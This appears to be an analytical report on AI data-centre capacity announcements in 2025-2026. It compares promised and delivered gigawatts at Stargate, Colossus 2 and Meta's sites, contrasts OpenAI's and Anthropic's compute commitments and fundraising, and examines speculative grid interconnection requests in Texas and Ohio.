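OpenAI has also come to rely more on rented computing capacity. Compute Forecast's *OpenAI's Chris Malone Departs as Data Center Strategy Shifts*, a trade-site article from August 2026, describes a shift from relying mainly on Stargate towards outside suppliers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. The change is smaller than it sounds, because Oracle and SoftBank were always going to own the chips at the seven Stargate sites.

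OpenAI's largest lease, at a former uranium plant in Pike County, Ohio, came the same month. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that construction will run through 2032. The 10 GW in the headline is the new power supply, including a $33 billion power plant, while the leases cover about 8 GW of computing. If those leases count, OpenAI has planned far more than the 10 GW it promised for Stargate in January 2025. About a tenth of that 10 GW is running.

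### Nvidia's letter of intent

Most coverage of Nvidia's letter left out its qualifications. According to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026), Nvidia said only that it "intends" to invest "up to" $100 billion, in stages, one for each gigawatt. The first gigawatt was due in the second half of 2026. Neither company named a site, and Sherwood News listed the location as question marks in its list of large projects.

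In December 2025 Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said the $100 billion deal with OpenAI was still not final and was not included in Nvidia's forecast of $500 billion in bookings. Talks stalled in late January, when some people at Nvidia reportedly doubted OpenAI's business model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called reports of a rift "insanity". In late February Nvidia committed $30 billion to OpenAI's funding round, with no condition about data centres. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in March that the full $100 billion was "probably not in the cards", partly because OpenAI was preparing to list its shares.

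The smaller deal was probably better for OpenAI in the short run. If the larger deal's stages were equal, OpenAI would have received about $10 billion from Nvidia by the end of 2026 for installing the first gigawatt on time. Instead it got a $30 billion commitment before installing anything.

The plan for Nvidia's chips continued in another form, the Ohio campus whose rent Nvidia partly guarantees. Its first 800 MW is due in 2028, about two years after the letter's date for the first gigawatt.

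### Nscale

Nscale, the British neocloud whose listing was in doubt by mid-October, drew attention because it had signed up large customers but had not yet delivered most of the capacity it had promised them. Customers with such contracts have agreed to pay, but they normally start paying only when the capacity arrives, and Nscale first has to find the power and borrow the money to build it.

Most of Nscale's capacity could be unbuilt and still on schedule. Even so, anyone buying its shares would have been paying for construction in advance, which investors had just refused to do for Firmus.

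### Memphis, Ohio and Louisiana

The largest AI data centre in Epoch's records is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which Elon Musk's company xAI built and SpaceX now owns. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reported that xAI bought a warehouse in March 2025 and had 200 MW running six months later. It also cited a forecast by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the site could pass a gigawatt about three months later.

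xAI's Colossus 2 took longer to build than announced. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the site's capacity at 239 MW in October 2025, 490 MW in April 2026 and 946 MW in June. By late November it had 1,246 MW. Even so, xAI went from clearing land to nearly a gigawatt in under sixteen months, much faster than usual.

It did so mainly by making its own electricity. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* reports about 1.3 GW of gas and battery capacity for the site, with no grid power. xAI put its turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get approval sooner. Anthropic has rented part of the site since June, so xAI is no longer its only user. A finished data centre therefore shows demand for computing, though not necessarily from the company that planned it.

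In July 2025, Meta announced Prometheus, a 1 GW campus in Ohio due in 2026, and Hyperion, a Louisiana campus that Mark Zuckerberg said would supply 5 GW, with part of that ready by 2030 (The Real Deal, 2025). Prometheus now has 676 MW of IT power, or 0.8 to 0.95 GW in total with the usual overheads. That is close to the promised 1 GW if Meta meant total power, but about a third short if it meant IT power.

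Meta's Hyperion campus has finished buildings, but nothing is running in them because the campus is still waiting for electricity. According to Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion*, satellite images showed three complete buildings by September 2026, with cooling almost installed, and several more under roofs. Entergy, the local utility, expects to finish two gas plants beside the campus, with a combined 1,508 MW, by the end of 2028 and another nearby in 2029. Epoch AI had earlier forecast that the first phase would start in January 2028, so the date has slipped by about eleven months.

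Cost figures for Meta's Hyperion site vary widely. Meta first planned to spend $10 billion. Donald Trump cited $50 billion in August 2025, and the latest estimate is $200 billion, according to The Next Web. Meta's joint venture with funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl, which own 80% of the venture, covers up to $27 billion, according to AI Directory. Epoch estimates that the nine buildings now planned will cost $78 billion, including chips.

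At Epoch's cost per megawatt, the $200 billion in Meta's largest claim would buy a little over 5 GW of IT power, which matches Zuckerberg's target. The planned buildings would have about 2.1 GW, less than half of that, though Meta has bought more land.

### Why projects fell short

Electricity is the clearest explanation for the delay at Hyperion. Meta has the money and has put up the buildings, and a company that only wanted to impress investors would hardly build them years before it could use them. At least three of the seven Stargate sites will generate their own power from gas to avoid waiting for a grid connection, which Epoch expects to save time but raise costs.

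A shortage of money explains less about the strongest companies' projects than one might expect. Epoch studied Anthropic's projects in August 2026 and concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing. However, borrowing costs rose in October, and OpenAI has a much larger cash shortfall than Anthropic. A shortage of money could explain what happened to the Abilene expansion, because Microsoft's interest suggests that the site, its power supply and its neighbours were not the problem. But OpenAI may have preferred newer chips somewhere else. Nvidia's reported doubts about OpenAI's business are better evidence that money mattered, though the reports rely on unnamed insiders.

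Plans for the data centre in Lordstown, Ohio, changed. SoftBank broke ground there in 2025 and expected to have it running in 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). By February 2026, satellite images showed some cleared land but no large data centre under construction. The site is mainly a factory where SoftBank and Foxconn make servers and data centre equipment, and Epoch expects no more than 0.3 GW of computing there.

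Local opposition has threatened future projects more than it has stopped existing ones. Lordstown has banned further data centres, and people near the Michigan site have fought it, but construction there has continued. *Texas lifts freeze on 1,800+ data center projects in Greg Abbott U-turn* (Haslam, 2026) reports that Texas stopped approving new data centre permits in August 2026 and resumed in November. Stargate's three Texas sites had begun construction before the freeze.

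Opposition to data centres is growing. Gallup found in March 2026 that 71% of American adults opposed AI data centres in their area, and the share who told the Pew Research Center that data centres are mostly bad for the environment rose from 39% in January to 54% by the summer, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*. *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that two days after the November elections, OpenAI promised "financial assurances" to protect other electricity users if it cancels or delays a project. If OpenAI keeps that promise, cancelling an announced site will cost it more.

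Some figures may never have been literal forecasts. In September 2025 OpenAI said that the sites in Lordstown, Ohio, and Milam County, Texas, "can" reach 1.5 GW within 18 months, which did not commit anyone to that date. SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy began clearing the Milam site that month, and Epoch now expects construction there to finish at the end of 2028. The schedule was possible, since xAI came close to a gigawatt in less than 18 months. But SB Energy had only moved into data centres that year, and it would have had to match the industry's fastest builder on its first large campus.

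The Nvidia letter fits the valuation explanation best of these cases because it had a very large headline figure, no site, and no penalty for either side. But within weeks Nvidia warned investors that there might never be a deal, and it left the money out of its forecast. A company trying to get the most out of the announcement would have had little reason to do either. Huang's explanation, that a coming stock market listing had changed what OpenAI needed, is also plausible.

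### Whether the legal form predicted delivery

Most of the announced gigawatts are not due yet, so it is fairer to judge the projects only on capacity that someone expected by the end of 2026.

| Capacity expected | Due | Commitment when announced | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, 1.2 GW | 2026 | Construction under way | Running, if the last two buildings are |
| Colossus 2, over 1 GW | About the end of 2025, on an outside forecast | Building bought, construction under way | Running, months later than forecast |
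| Prometheus, 1 GW | 2026 | Meta's own construction | Mostly running |
| Shackelford County, Texas, first building | Late 2026 | Signed deal, construction under way | Epoch expects it to run from August 2027 |
| Lordstown | 2026 | Public target | No large data centre visible in February |
| First gigawatt under Nvidia's letter | Second half of 2026 | Letter of intent | Nvidia and OpenAI abandoned the plan |

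Three of the four projects with firm commitments delivered, and neither of the other two did. This is consistent with legal form mattering, but six cases are very few. If three of the six had succeeded at random, there would be a one-in-five chance that all three were firm projects. Four of the six involve OpenAI, so one company's troubles could explain several failures. SoftBank had broken ground at Lordstown, so that project could arguably be counted as firm.

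Shackelford is the firm project that is late, though its lateness depends partly on what counts as finished. Vantage, the developer, promised to hand over the first building in late 2026, and a Texas state filing now gives February 2027. Epoch allows another six months after that for installing and testing the computers.

Access to electricity may be a better guide than contracts to how an announced project will progress. Abilene had a substation big enough for its first two buildings before Stargate existed, and xAI brought its own turbines. Hyperion had money, land and construction under way, but no power plant. Three sites are too few to settle this, but someone judging a new announcement could learn a good deal by asking where the power will come from and when.

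SpaceX's plans for 2027 will be a harder test of whether companies meet their public targets. *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) reports that SpaceX plans about 13 GW of data centres that year, up from 10 GW two months earlier. It had 3.6 GW under construction in early November. The three SemiAnalysis writers say they have identified sites for more than 9 GW, and they think the plan is possible. At the pace of Colossus 2, a campus started in November would approach a gigawatt in about March 2028, so SpaceX would have to build faster than its own record or at many sites at once.

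## OpenAI and Anthropic compared, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products, rent computing from many of the same suppliers and raise money from many of the same investors, but they have talked about infrastructure very differently. In late 2025 OpenAI publicised a total that probably included deals it had not completed. By the autumn of 2026 Anthropic had signed contracts worth several times what it had announced. If investors value a company more highly for announcing capacity, OpenAI should have gained more from its approach.

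### OpenAI's changing total

| Date | Funding and listing | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| September and October 2025 | Investors value OpenAI at about $500 billion | $300 billion Oracle contract, Nvidia's letter for 10 GW, AMD and Broadcom deals for 16 GW |
| November 2025 | None | $38 billion Amazon contract; Altman puts commitments at about $1.4 trillion |
| February 2026 | $110 billion from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank | About $600 billion planned by 2030; new computing deals with Amazon and Nvidia |
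| March 2026 | Round reaches $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion | None |
| June 2026 | Confidential filing for a listing | None |
| July 2026 | None | Target rises to $750 billion; a private presentation shows $856 billion |
| August 2026 | None | Leases on about 8 GW in Ohio |
| September 2026 | Seeks $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more; Altman rules out a 2026 listing | None |
| October 2026 | Seeks $20 billion at $1.25 trillion | Negotiates an option on capacity in the Gulf |
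| November 2026 | Has raised $15 billion | None |

Altman gave the $1.4 trillion figure in a post on X on November 6, 2025, and said it covered the next eight years (Bort, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI has $20B ARR*). A few days earlier, the investor Brad Gerstner had asked him on a podcast how a company with a reported $13 billion of annual revenue could promise so much. Altman replied that revenue was "well more" than that and called the spending a "forward bet" on growth (Ma, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s revenue is ‘well more’ than reports*). His revenue claim was true of the run-rate, which he expected to pass $20 billion by the end of the year, but revenue for all of 2025 was $13 billion. That was $3 billion above OpenAI's internal target, and the company spent $34 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*).

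OpenAI's $1.4 trillion figure probably included plans as well as contracts. At $50 billion per gigawatt, the low end of the range Nvidia quotes, it would buy 28 GW, a total OpenAI could hardly reach without counting Nvidia's letter of intent. The investor Tunguz added up OpenAI's deals and got $1.15 trillion for 2025 to 2035, a smaller sum over a longer period.

*OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that in February 2026 OpenAI told investors it planned to spend about $600 billion by 2030. The $1.4 trillion figure is more than twice as large, but it covers eight years from November 2025, to late 2033. How much OpenAI cut depends on how it had expected to spread the $1.4 trillion over those years.

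| Spending pattern over the eight years | Spending in the first five years | Change implied by $600 billion |
|---|---|---|
| The same amount every year | $875 billion | Down 31% |
| A small first year, then equal yearly increases | $583 billion | Up 3% |

The second pattern is closer to how companies build data centres, because sites take two years or more to reach full size. So OpenAI may have cut its plans by about a third in February, or it may have cut nothing and stopped quoting figures for the later years.

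In July OpenAI raised the target again, by a quarter, to $750 billion by 2030, according to *OpenAI flambe* (Rochefort, 2026). A presentation it prepared that month for a computing deal put computing and infrastructure at about $856 billion for 2026 to 2030, according to Financial Times reporting cited in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). Stan warns that the February figure of $600 billion was for computing alone, so some of the 43% increase may come from a wider definition. The $856 billion averages $171 billion a year over five years, compared with $175 billion a year for the original $1.4 trillion over eight years.

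OpenAI's forecast of its 2030 revenue also rose, from more than $280 billion in February to $350 billion by July. That is a 25% increase, the same as the increase in its computing target from $600 billion to $750 billion. This fits the demand explanation, since a company that expects to sell 25% more AI needs roughly 25% more computing. The evidence is weaker because OpenAI made both forecasts.

### Did the February target follow investors' taste?

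Economists say a company is catering when it chooses investments or announcements because current investors favour them. Such a company should announce more when investors like spending and less when they don't, and OpenAI seems to have done the latter in February 2026. By February 20 it had given investors a lower spending figure of $600 billion, which Futurism linked to their growing unease about capital spending. The timing also fits, because a week later OpenAI announced $110 billion of new money at a valuation of $730 billion before the investment.

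OpenAI raised its spending target above $600 billion in July, which is harder to explain as a response to investors' mood because investors had become more hostile to spending by then. Alphabet's shares fell 7% on July 23 after it raised its capex forecast, and news of OpenAI's higher target came out the same day.

Catering could still explain the difference if OpenAI adjusted its figure to the audience. It gave investors the lower figure in February and put the higher one, $856 billion, in a private July presentation to a computing partner, which would want to see large orders before deciding how much to build. The public learned of the higher figure only because the Financial Times obtained the presentation. But a lab competing for sites would also keep its largest plans private, and the July presentation showed higher expected revenue than the February one. The February figure is therefore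 weak evidence for catering. It would be weak even without the July presentation, because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the plan shrank.

OpenAI's announcements also changed. In autumn 2025 they were mostly public targets and multi-year totals. On February 27, 2026, in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), OpenAI announced computing deals alongside cash from two of the suppliers, Amazon ($50 billion) and Nvidia ($30 billion). A lab would respond in roughly this way if investors had learned to discount vague totals, as the signalling models predict.

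### The delayed listing and the smaller round

OpenAI was expected to go public in 2026. In late June, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company might wait because Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. Altman gave a different reason in September. He said OpenAI had "a lot of stuff to do" on safety, alignment and cooperation between the industry and governments, and that it was an "ill-advised moment" to list (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He also said markets were not the cause (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*).

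Neither reason fully explains what OpenAI did. If the aim was a $1 trillion valuation, OpenAI had reached it on paper by the autumn, when private investors were valuing it at $1.25 trillion, and it still did not list. But a few friendly investors may pay a price that the stock market wouldn't, so Altman could reasonably have doubted that the public would match it. If the reason was safety, it is not obvious why it ruled out public shareholders but not $30 billion from private ones. One possible answer is that public shareholders can sue and demand quarterly results, and a company that expects to slow down for safety might want to avoid both.

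Waiting also lets OpenAI keep its computing contracts private, whereas listing forced Anthropic to publish its own. No source reports this as a motive, but OpenAI's totals have moved between $600 billion and $1.4 trillion, and publishing the contracts would raise awkward questions about them.

In September, OpenAI sought $30 billion in a private round at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more. In late October it cut the valuation to $1.25 trillion and then the target to about $20 billion, because some investors reduced their commitments as AI shares fell (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*). On December 1 the round was still open, and OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*).

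These investors already knew about the Ohio leases, so 8 GW of signed capacity did not prevent OpenAI from cutting the round's price and size. That doesn't mean the leases hurt the round. OpenAI cut the price by 11%. When it cut the size, the Nasdaq was 7.8% below its record and most AI companies had fallen further, so the market decline alone could explain the lower price.

The largest backers were likely to be investors from the United Arab Emirates, including MGX, and the deal would also give OpenAI an option to lease new capacity there. The option would not require OpenAI to lease anything, and the company may have wanted to avoid a firm commitment while investors were nervous.

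### Anthropic's growing commitments

| Date | Funding and listing | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Round at $183 billion | None |
| November 2025 | None | $50 billion of American data centres announced |
| December 2025 | None | Amodei warns about overcommitting; $54.6 billion of purchase commitments and $50.2 billion of leases not yet commenced at year end |
| February 2026 | Round at $380 billion | None |
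| April 2026 | Amazon invests $5 billion and promises up to $20 billion more | Over $100 billion of computing from Amazon; about 3.5 GW of Google chips through Broadcom |
| May 2026 | $65 billion at $965 billion | SpaceX contract at $1.25 billion a month |
| June 2026 | Confidential filing for a listing | $265.6 billion of purchase commitments and $321.4 billion of leases not yet commenced by June 30 |
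| July to October 2026 | Public filing on October 26 | About $245 billion of further minimum obligations |
| November 2026 | Listing at $1.5 trillion | Published total of $895.4 billion, then $900.9 billion |

At the DealBook Summit in December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a lab that orders too little computing capacity loses customers to competitors, while one that orders too much may not earn enough to pay for it. Anthropic therefore planned around a low-growth scenario that it expected to beat about nine times out of ten, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

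Taken literally, Amodei's rule means ordering only capacity that the lab is 90% sure to need. A lab that maximised expected profit would order capacity it was 79% sure to need, even on the lowest estimate of what extra computing earns. The rule makes sense for a company that fears bankruptcy more than lost sales.

From December 2025 to June 2026, Anthropic's purchase commitments rose almost fivefold and its leases not yet commenced rose more than sixfold. These increases need not reflect a sudden change of mind, because revenue was growing just as fast, and a 10th-percentile growth scenario drawn up in June 2026 would have been far higher than one from December 2025.

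The payment schedule provides a rough check on whether Anthropic kept to the rule. The November 10 version of its prospectus lists $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026 and a total of $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030. The other $449 billion is due between 2031 and 2045. Payments average $106 billion a year until the end of 2030 and $30 billion a year afterwards.

If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter pace of $68 billion a year and its non-computing costs, excluding share-based pay, stayed at about $18 billion a year, it would take in $288 billion and pay out about $530 billion by the end of 2030, a shortfall of roughly $242 billion. It held about $131 billion when it filed. It then sold 1.127 billion shares in the listing, including 147 million that the underwriters had an option to buy, and completed a private placement planned at $26 billion (Anthropic,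 2026). The proceeds, apart from the small part that went to existing holders who sold shares, brought the company's cash to nearly $250 billion.

On this estimate, Anthropic could just about pay its bills until the end of 2030 with no growth. Without the $118 billion from the listing and the placement, the money would have run out in 2029. With growth of 20% a year, it would have lasted beyond 2030 even without the listing. That is broadly consistent with Amodei's rule, since 20% is very low for a company that grew 47% in its bad quarter. The estimate leaves out price cuts that might shrink revenue, and any computing Anthropic needs beyond what it has already signed for.

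### Power contracts that outlast the chips

Some of Anthropic's power contracts will run for twenty years, four times as long as its leases on chips from Broadcom. According to Global Data Center Hub, some planned sites will have their own gas plants, and Anthropic has guaranteed a data centre operator's power contract for up to $500 million.

A site with a twenty-year power contract needs about four generations of chips to use all of its electricity. At Van Nieuwerburgh's cost of $28 billion per gigawatt, the three later generations would cost $84 billion per gigawatt, and Anthropic hasn't committed to most of that spending. Its spending will therefore probably fall less after 2030 than its obligations do. The obligations fall mostly because the chip leases end while the power contracts continue.

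The twenty-year terms are better explained by competition for scarce inputs than by a wish to impress investors. Power is a small part of a data centre's cost, so a power contract adds little to a headline total, and few investors had heard about the terms before Anthropic filed. A developer can't finance a gas plant without a buyer who will pay for decades. Anthropic made that long commitment for the input that would be hardest to buy later.

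### Why the published totals differ

Between September and November 2026, journalists and analysts published totals for Anthropic's computing commitments that ranged from $180 billion to $901 billion because they counted different things.

AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) counted only the deals in Anthropic's announcements. Parekh repeated The Information's count of computing deals, which predates Anthropic's first public filing. The later totals come from the prospectus, but they differ in what they include.

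| Total | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Over $180 billion | AllMind, September | Anthropic's own announcements |
| $475 billion | Kahn, October | Cloud computing from its main partners |
| $517 billion | The Information, September | Computing deals known before the filing |
| $542 billion to $567 billion | Forlini, October | Includes an estimate for Google chips that Anthropic leaves out of its table |
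| Up to $750 billion | Kahn, October | Cloud computing plus deals to lease chips |
| $832 billion | Sum of the first filing's figures | Purchase commitments, leases not yet commenced and later additions, with some overlap |
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic, November 2 | Purchase commitments and leases signed by then |
| $900.9 billion | Anthropic, November 10 | The same, eight days later |

*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic's firmest commitments come to a smaller sum, $276.2 billion, which it owes whether or not it uses the capacity. That includes at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic pays even this money only as the cloud companies deliver the capacity.

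Parekh's headline compares Anthropic's $517 billion in signed deals with the $750 billion OpenAI plans to spend by 2030. This is misleading because Anthropic's deals run over many years and OpenAI's figure is a plan. Anthropic has committed to $451.6 billion through 2030, and OpenAI plans to spend $856 billion over the same period. OpenAI has not published how much of its plan is under contract.

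### Do commitments cluster before fundraising?

Both companies appear to time infrastructure announcements ahead of raising money. OpenAI made its largest group of announcements in the three to five months before its February 2026 round, and it signed the Ohio leases a month before asking for another $30 billion. Anthropic published its $895.4 billion total sixteen days before it priced its shares.

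But companies that raise money this often can hardly avoid making announcements shortly before a funding round. Anthropic raised money in September 2025 and in February, May and November 2026. Of the fifteen months from September 2025 to November 2026, twelve were either a month in which it raised money or one of the three months before, so an announcement made on a random date in that period would have had an 80% chance of looking well timed.

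The rate at which Anthropic signed contracts is a better test. In the first half of 2026, its purchase commitments and leases not yet commenced rose by a combined $482 billion, or about $80 billion a month. From July until the first public filing in late October, new agreements added about $63 billion a month, or about $75 billion a month using the November 2 total. If Anthropic had been signing contracts to impress the public before its listing, the rate should have gone up, but if anything it went down. However, the first-half contracts might have been meant to impress private investors, since Anthropic sold them $65 billion of shares in May.

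Anthropic's choice of which deals to publicise supports the same conclusion. By September it had announced about $180 billion of deals, less than a third of the $587 billion it had signed by the end of June. One more project became public between the filing and the listing, a partnership in which GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, and funds managed by Macquarie will own data centres for Anthropic.

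In some deals, the investment and the computing purchase were part of the same agreement, so neither came first. Amazon, for example, invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic as part of agreements under which they buy its computing capacity.

### Did investors pay for capacity or for revenue?

The table compares how much valuations, revenue and computing plans grew over roughly a year.

| | Valuation | Revenue | Computing |
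|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $500 billion to $1.25 trillion (2.5 times) | $13 billion in 2025 to a forecast $36 billion in 2026 (2.8 times) | Plans of $175 billion a year to $171 billion a year (unchanged) |
| Anthropic | $183 billion to $1.5 trillion (8.2 times) | $1.4 billion to $17.0 billion a quarter (12 times) | Commitments of $105 billion to $901 billion (8.6 times) |

OpenAI is the more useful case, because its computing plans did not grow. Its valuation still rose 2.5 times, close to its revenue growth. If investors had been paying mainly for the size of the plans, the valuation should have stayed about the same. The comparison can't rule out, however, that investors paid for plans that became more believable over the year, as OpenAI replaced letters of intent with signed leases.

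Anthropic's row doesn't show whether investors pay for capacity or for revenue. Its commitments grew almost exactly as fast as its valuation, and its revenue grew faster than either. Investors could be paying for capacity, which would explain the match, or they could be paying for revenue and applying a lower multiple because the company is larger.

Investors paid about 35 times OpenAI's forecast revenue for 2026 and about 30 times Anthropic's, if Anthropic's fourth quarter matches its third. The small premium could reflect OpenAI's larger plans or the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT, or it may not exist. In July, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that growth had sped up, and 赵, in *OpenAI年化收入提速，CFO内部喊话*, takes this to mean that OpenAI added more run-rate revenue in that month than in the whole second quarter. That would put the run-rate near $60 billion and the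 valuation at 21 times run-rate revenue, slightly below Anthropic's 22 times. Huxiu's *OpenAI首席财务官“放暖风”* (2026) takes the remark to mean only that July's run-rate was higher than the second quarter's.

In June, PitchBook (2026) scored the leading private AI companies on five measures, giving the most weight, 25%, to the quality of their revenue. The only measure about infrastructure was independence in computing, weighted at 15%, and none rewarded a company for the number of gigawatts it had announced. Anthropic scored 8.2 out of 10 and OpenAI 4.8. Anthropic's valuation had overtaken OpenAI's in May, although Anthropic had publicly announced far less computing capacity.

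### What two companies cannot prove

Two companies are a very small sample, and these two affect each other. OpenAI wanted to close its autumn round before Anthropic listed because they draw on similar investors, according to Dina. Some of the money that went to one would therefore otherwise have gone to the other. They also compete for customers. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, told staff in July that some heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool were looking for alternatives after receiving very large bills. When one lab's revenue growth slows because the other's speeds up, the difference between them exaggerates how much either depends on growth.

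A lab with more customers also has reason to commit to more computing capacity, and more capacity lets it serve more customers. Altman warned on the podcast in 2025 that OpenAI's revenue could fall short if it failed to get enough capacity. If both effects are at work, revenue, commitments and valuation will rise together whether or not investors care about announcements.

A fairer test would need a lab that announced a lot of capacity while its revenue stalled, or one whose revenue grew rapidly while it signed almost no capacity deals. No leading lab fits either description. OpenAI must publish a prospectus before it can list in 2027, which will at least let readers compare its contracts with Anthropic's.

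## Power requests for data centres that may not be built

Companies request grid connections years before a site needs electricity. By August 2026, they had asked to connect more than 474 GW of new demand to the main Texas grid, according to the Texas Tribune (2026). About 90% of that demand was for data centres, and the total is over five times the grid's record peak demand.

Regulators suspect that much of this demand is speculative. Companies might be inflating their requests to impress investors, which critics say is also why they announce bragawatts. But a request costs little to file, and that alone could explain most of the queue.

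### What a place in the queue costs

AEP Ohio, the state's largest utility, sets out its procedure for power requests in its *Data Center Tariff*, which contains its regulated prices and terms. A developer must own or lease a site, or hold an option on it, and say how much power it will eventually need and how quickly. It also pays for a study of the lines and substations required, which costs $10,000 for the smallest projects the tariff covers and $100,000 for those of 100 MW or more.

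The utility tries to finish the study within 45 to 60 days and then offers two contracts. Under the first, the developer repays all the utility's construction costs if it cancels the project or delays it by more than a year. The second sets minimum payments for up to twelve years. The developer has 60 days to sign.

Every step before the contracts are signed is cheap. For a 300 MW site, the study costs about $100,000, or $330 per megawatt, while the whole project would cost roughly $12 billion at Van Nieuwerburgh's prices.

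Developers also have good reason to request power early. A high-voltage line or substation takes about twice as long to build as a data centre (O'Sullivan 2026, *Data centers and AI*), so a developer that joins the queue only after finding a tenant may lose that tenant.

### Why one project may file in several places

Suppose a place in the queue costs $200,000, including an option on the land, and a 300 MW site with a confirmed power supply would earn the developer $50 million. The request is worth making if the chance of success is above 0.4%. At a 1% chance, the expected return is $500,000, but 99 out of 100 such requests would fail, even though each was worth making.

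A company that definitely wants a site has a reason to file more than one power request. Suppose it needs only one site, and each utility has an independent 40% chance of supplying power in time.

| Requests filed | Chance that at least one succeeds | Expected gain from the last request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | $20 million |
| 2 | 64% | $12 million |
| 3 | 78% | $7.2 million |
| 5 | 92% | $2.6 million |
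| 10 | 99% | $0.2 million |

The company should file ten requests, the last of which only just pays for itself. Utilities would then have requests for 3,000 MW from a company that wants 300 MW. If each request cost a nonrefundable $15 million, the company would file only one.

Energy Central's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* reports that many power requests in Texas appeared to be "phantom" demand from hyperscalers comparing several sites. Nobody has published a count of the duplicate requests.

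### How large the queues are

The Texas queue of large-load requests grew 270% in 2025, to about 226 GW in December (Wang 2025, *Texas large load requests up 270% in 2025 on data center growth*). It had reached 438 GW by June 2026 (Walton 2026, *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*) and passed 470 GW by August.

An independent tracker that compiles slides from ERCOT, the grid's operator, found that ERCOT had approved about 9.0 GW to switch on by March and that 3.9 GW was operating (lli-radar's *439 gigawatts are waiting. 3.9 are live*). The operating capacity was under 1% of the queue, but most of the requests are for later years, so this share isn't a failure rate.

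A better check is to compare the requests with what companies could build. Data centres account for about 427 GW of the August total, which would cost $17.5 trillion at $41 billion per gigawatt. That is more than twenty times what the five largest hyperscalers were expected to spend in 2026. The 427 GW is also about three and a half times the new data centre capacity that the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects by 2030, which is 120 GW.

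The IEA's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, found the same mismatch elsewhere. O'Sullivan reports that in several large markets, the announced data centres would need more power than the whole local system supplies at its peak. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) names Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland as places where plans far exceed what grids can now support. The IEA also used satellite data to identify 93 large AI sites under construction, which will need around 50 GW. The Texas queue alone is more than nine times as large.

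Utilities' figures vary widely because they count different things. Oncor, a Texas utility, had a pipeline of nearly 300 GW (Penrod, 2026, *Oncor weighs impact of Texas data center freeze*). Duke Energy, which serves several states, had 7.6 GW, all under signed service agreements, according to Data Center World's *Data Center Digest*.

### The Texas pause

On August 3, 2026, the governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, ordered regulators to stop approving data centre connections until they had audited the proposed projects. State officials knew little about the projects. Regulators had surveyed 377 companies about their water and power use, and 28 had replied.

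The research firm BloombergNEF estimated that the pause could delay 49.8 GW of data centres and cost developers up to $15 billion (Patel (2026), in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). The order covered the whole queue, but BloombergNEF evidently considered only about a tenth of it serious enough to count as delayed. Data Center World puts the 49.8 GW at roughly a fifth of the American pipeline. That implies a national total of about 250 GW, little more than half the size of the Texas queue.

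ERCOT had only 17 large projects, mostly data centres, that had passed every check except the final approval, according to Utility Dive. Together they would eventually draw 6.6 GW.

The permit reviews that resumed in November concern environmental rules (Rains, 2026, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*). The grid audit is separate, and ERCOT aims to report on it by December 10.

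### What happened when Ohio raised the price

If most requests exist because they cost little to make, they should disappear when the cost rises. The best test so far is AEP Ohio, which stopped connecting new data centres in 2023 because it was short of grid capacity and reopened its queue under the new tariff in July 2025.

| Stage | What developers had to do | Demand |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tariff | Express interest | More than 30 GW |
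| Load study | Pay up to $100,000 and control a site | 13.0 GW at 36 sites |
| Contract | Accept minimum payments and, in many cases, post collateral | 5.6 GW |

New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks* reports these figures from a letter AEP Ohio sent regulators in February 2026. Each step removed about 57% of what was left.

The contracts are much more expensive than the study. A customer pays for up to 85% of the capacity it signed for, whether or not it uses the power. The previous limit was 65%, according to the law firm Vorys. At an illustrative price of $10 a month per kilowatt, a 300 MW customer would owe at least $31 million a year at full size, and about $332 million over twelve years with a gradual start. It would have to post half of the twelve-year total, $166 million, as collateral unless it had a strong credit rating and plenty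 of cash.

The $166 million is little more than 1% of the cost of the data centre for a company that will build it, and that company would have paid for the electricity anyway. The same sum is prohibitive for a developer with an option on a field and no tenant. The contract therefore separates strong applicants from weak ones, as in the signalling models.

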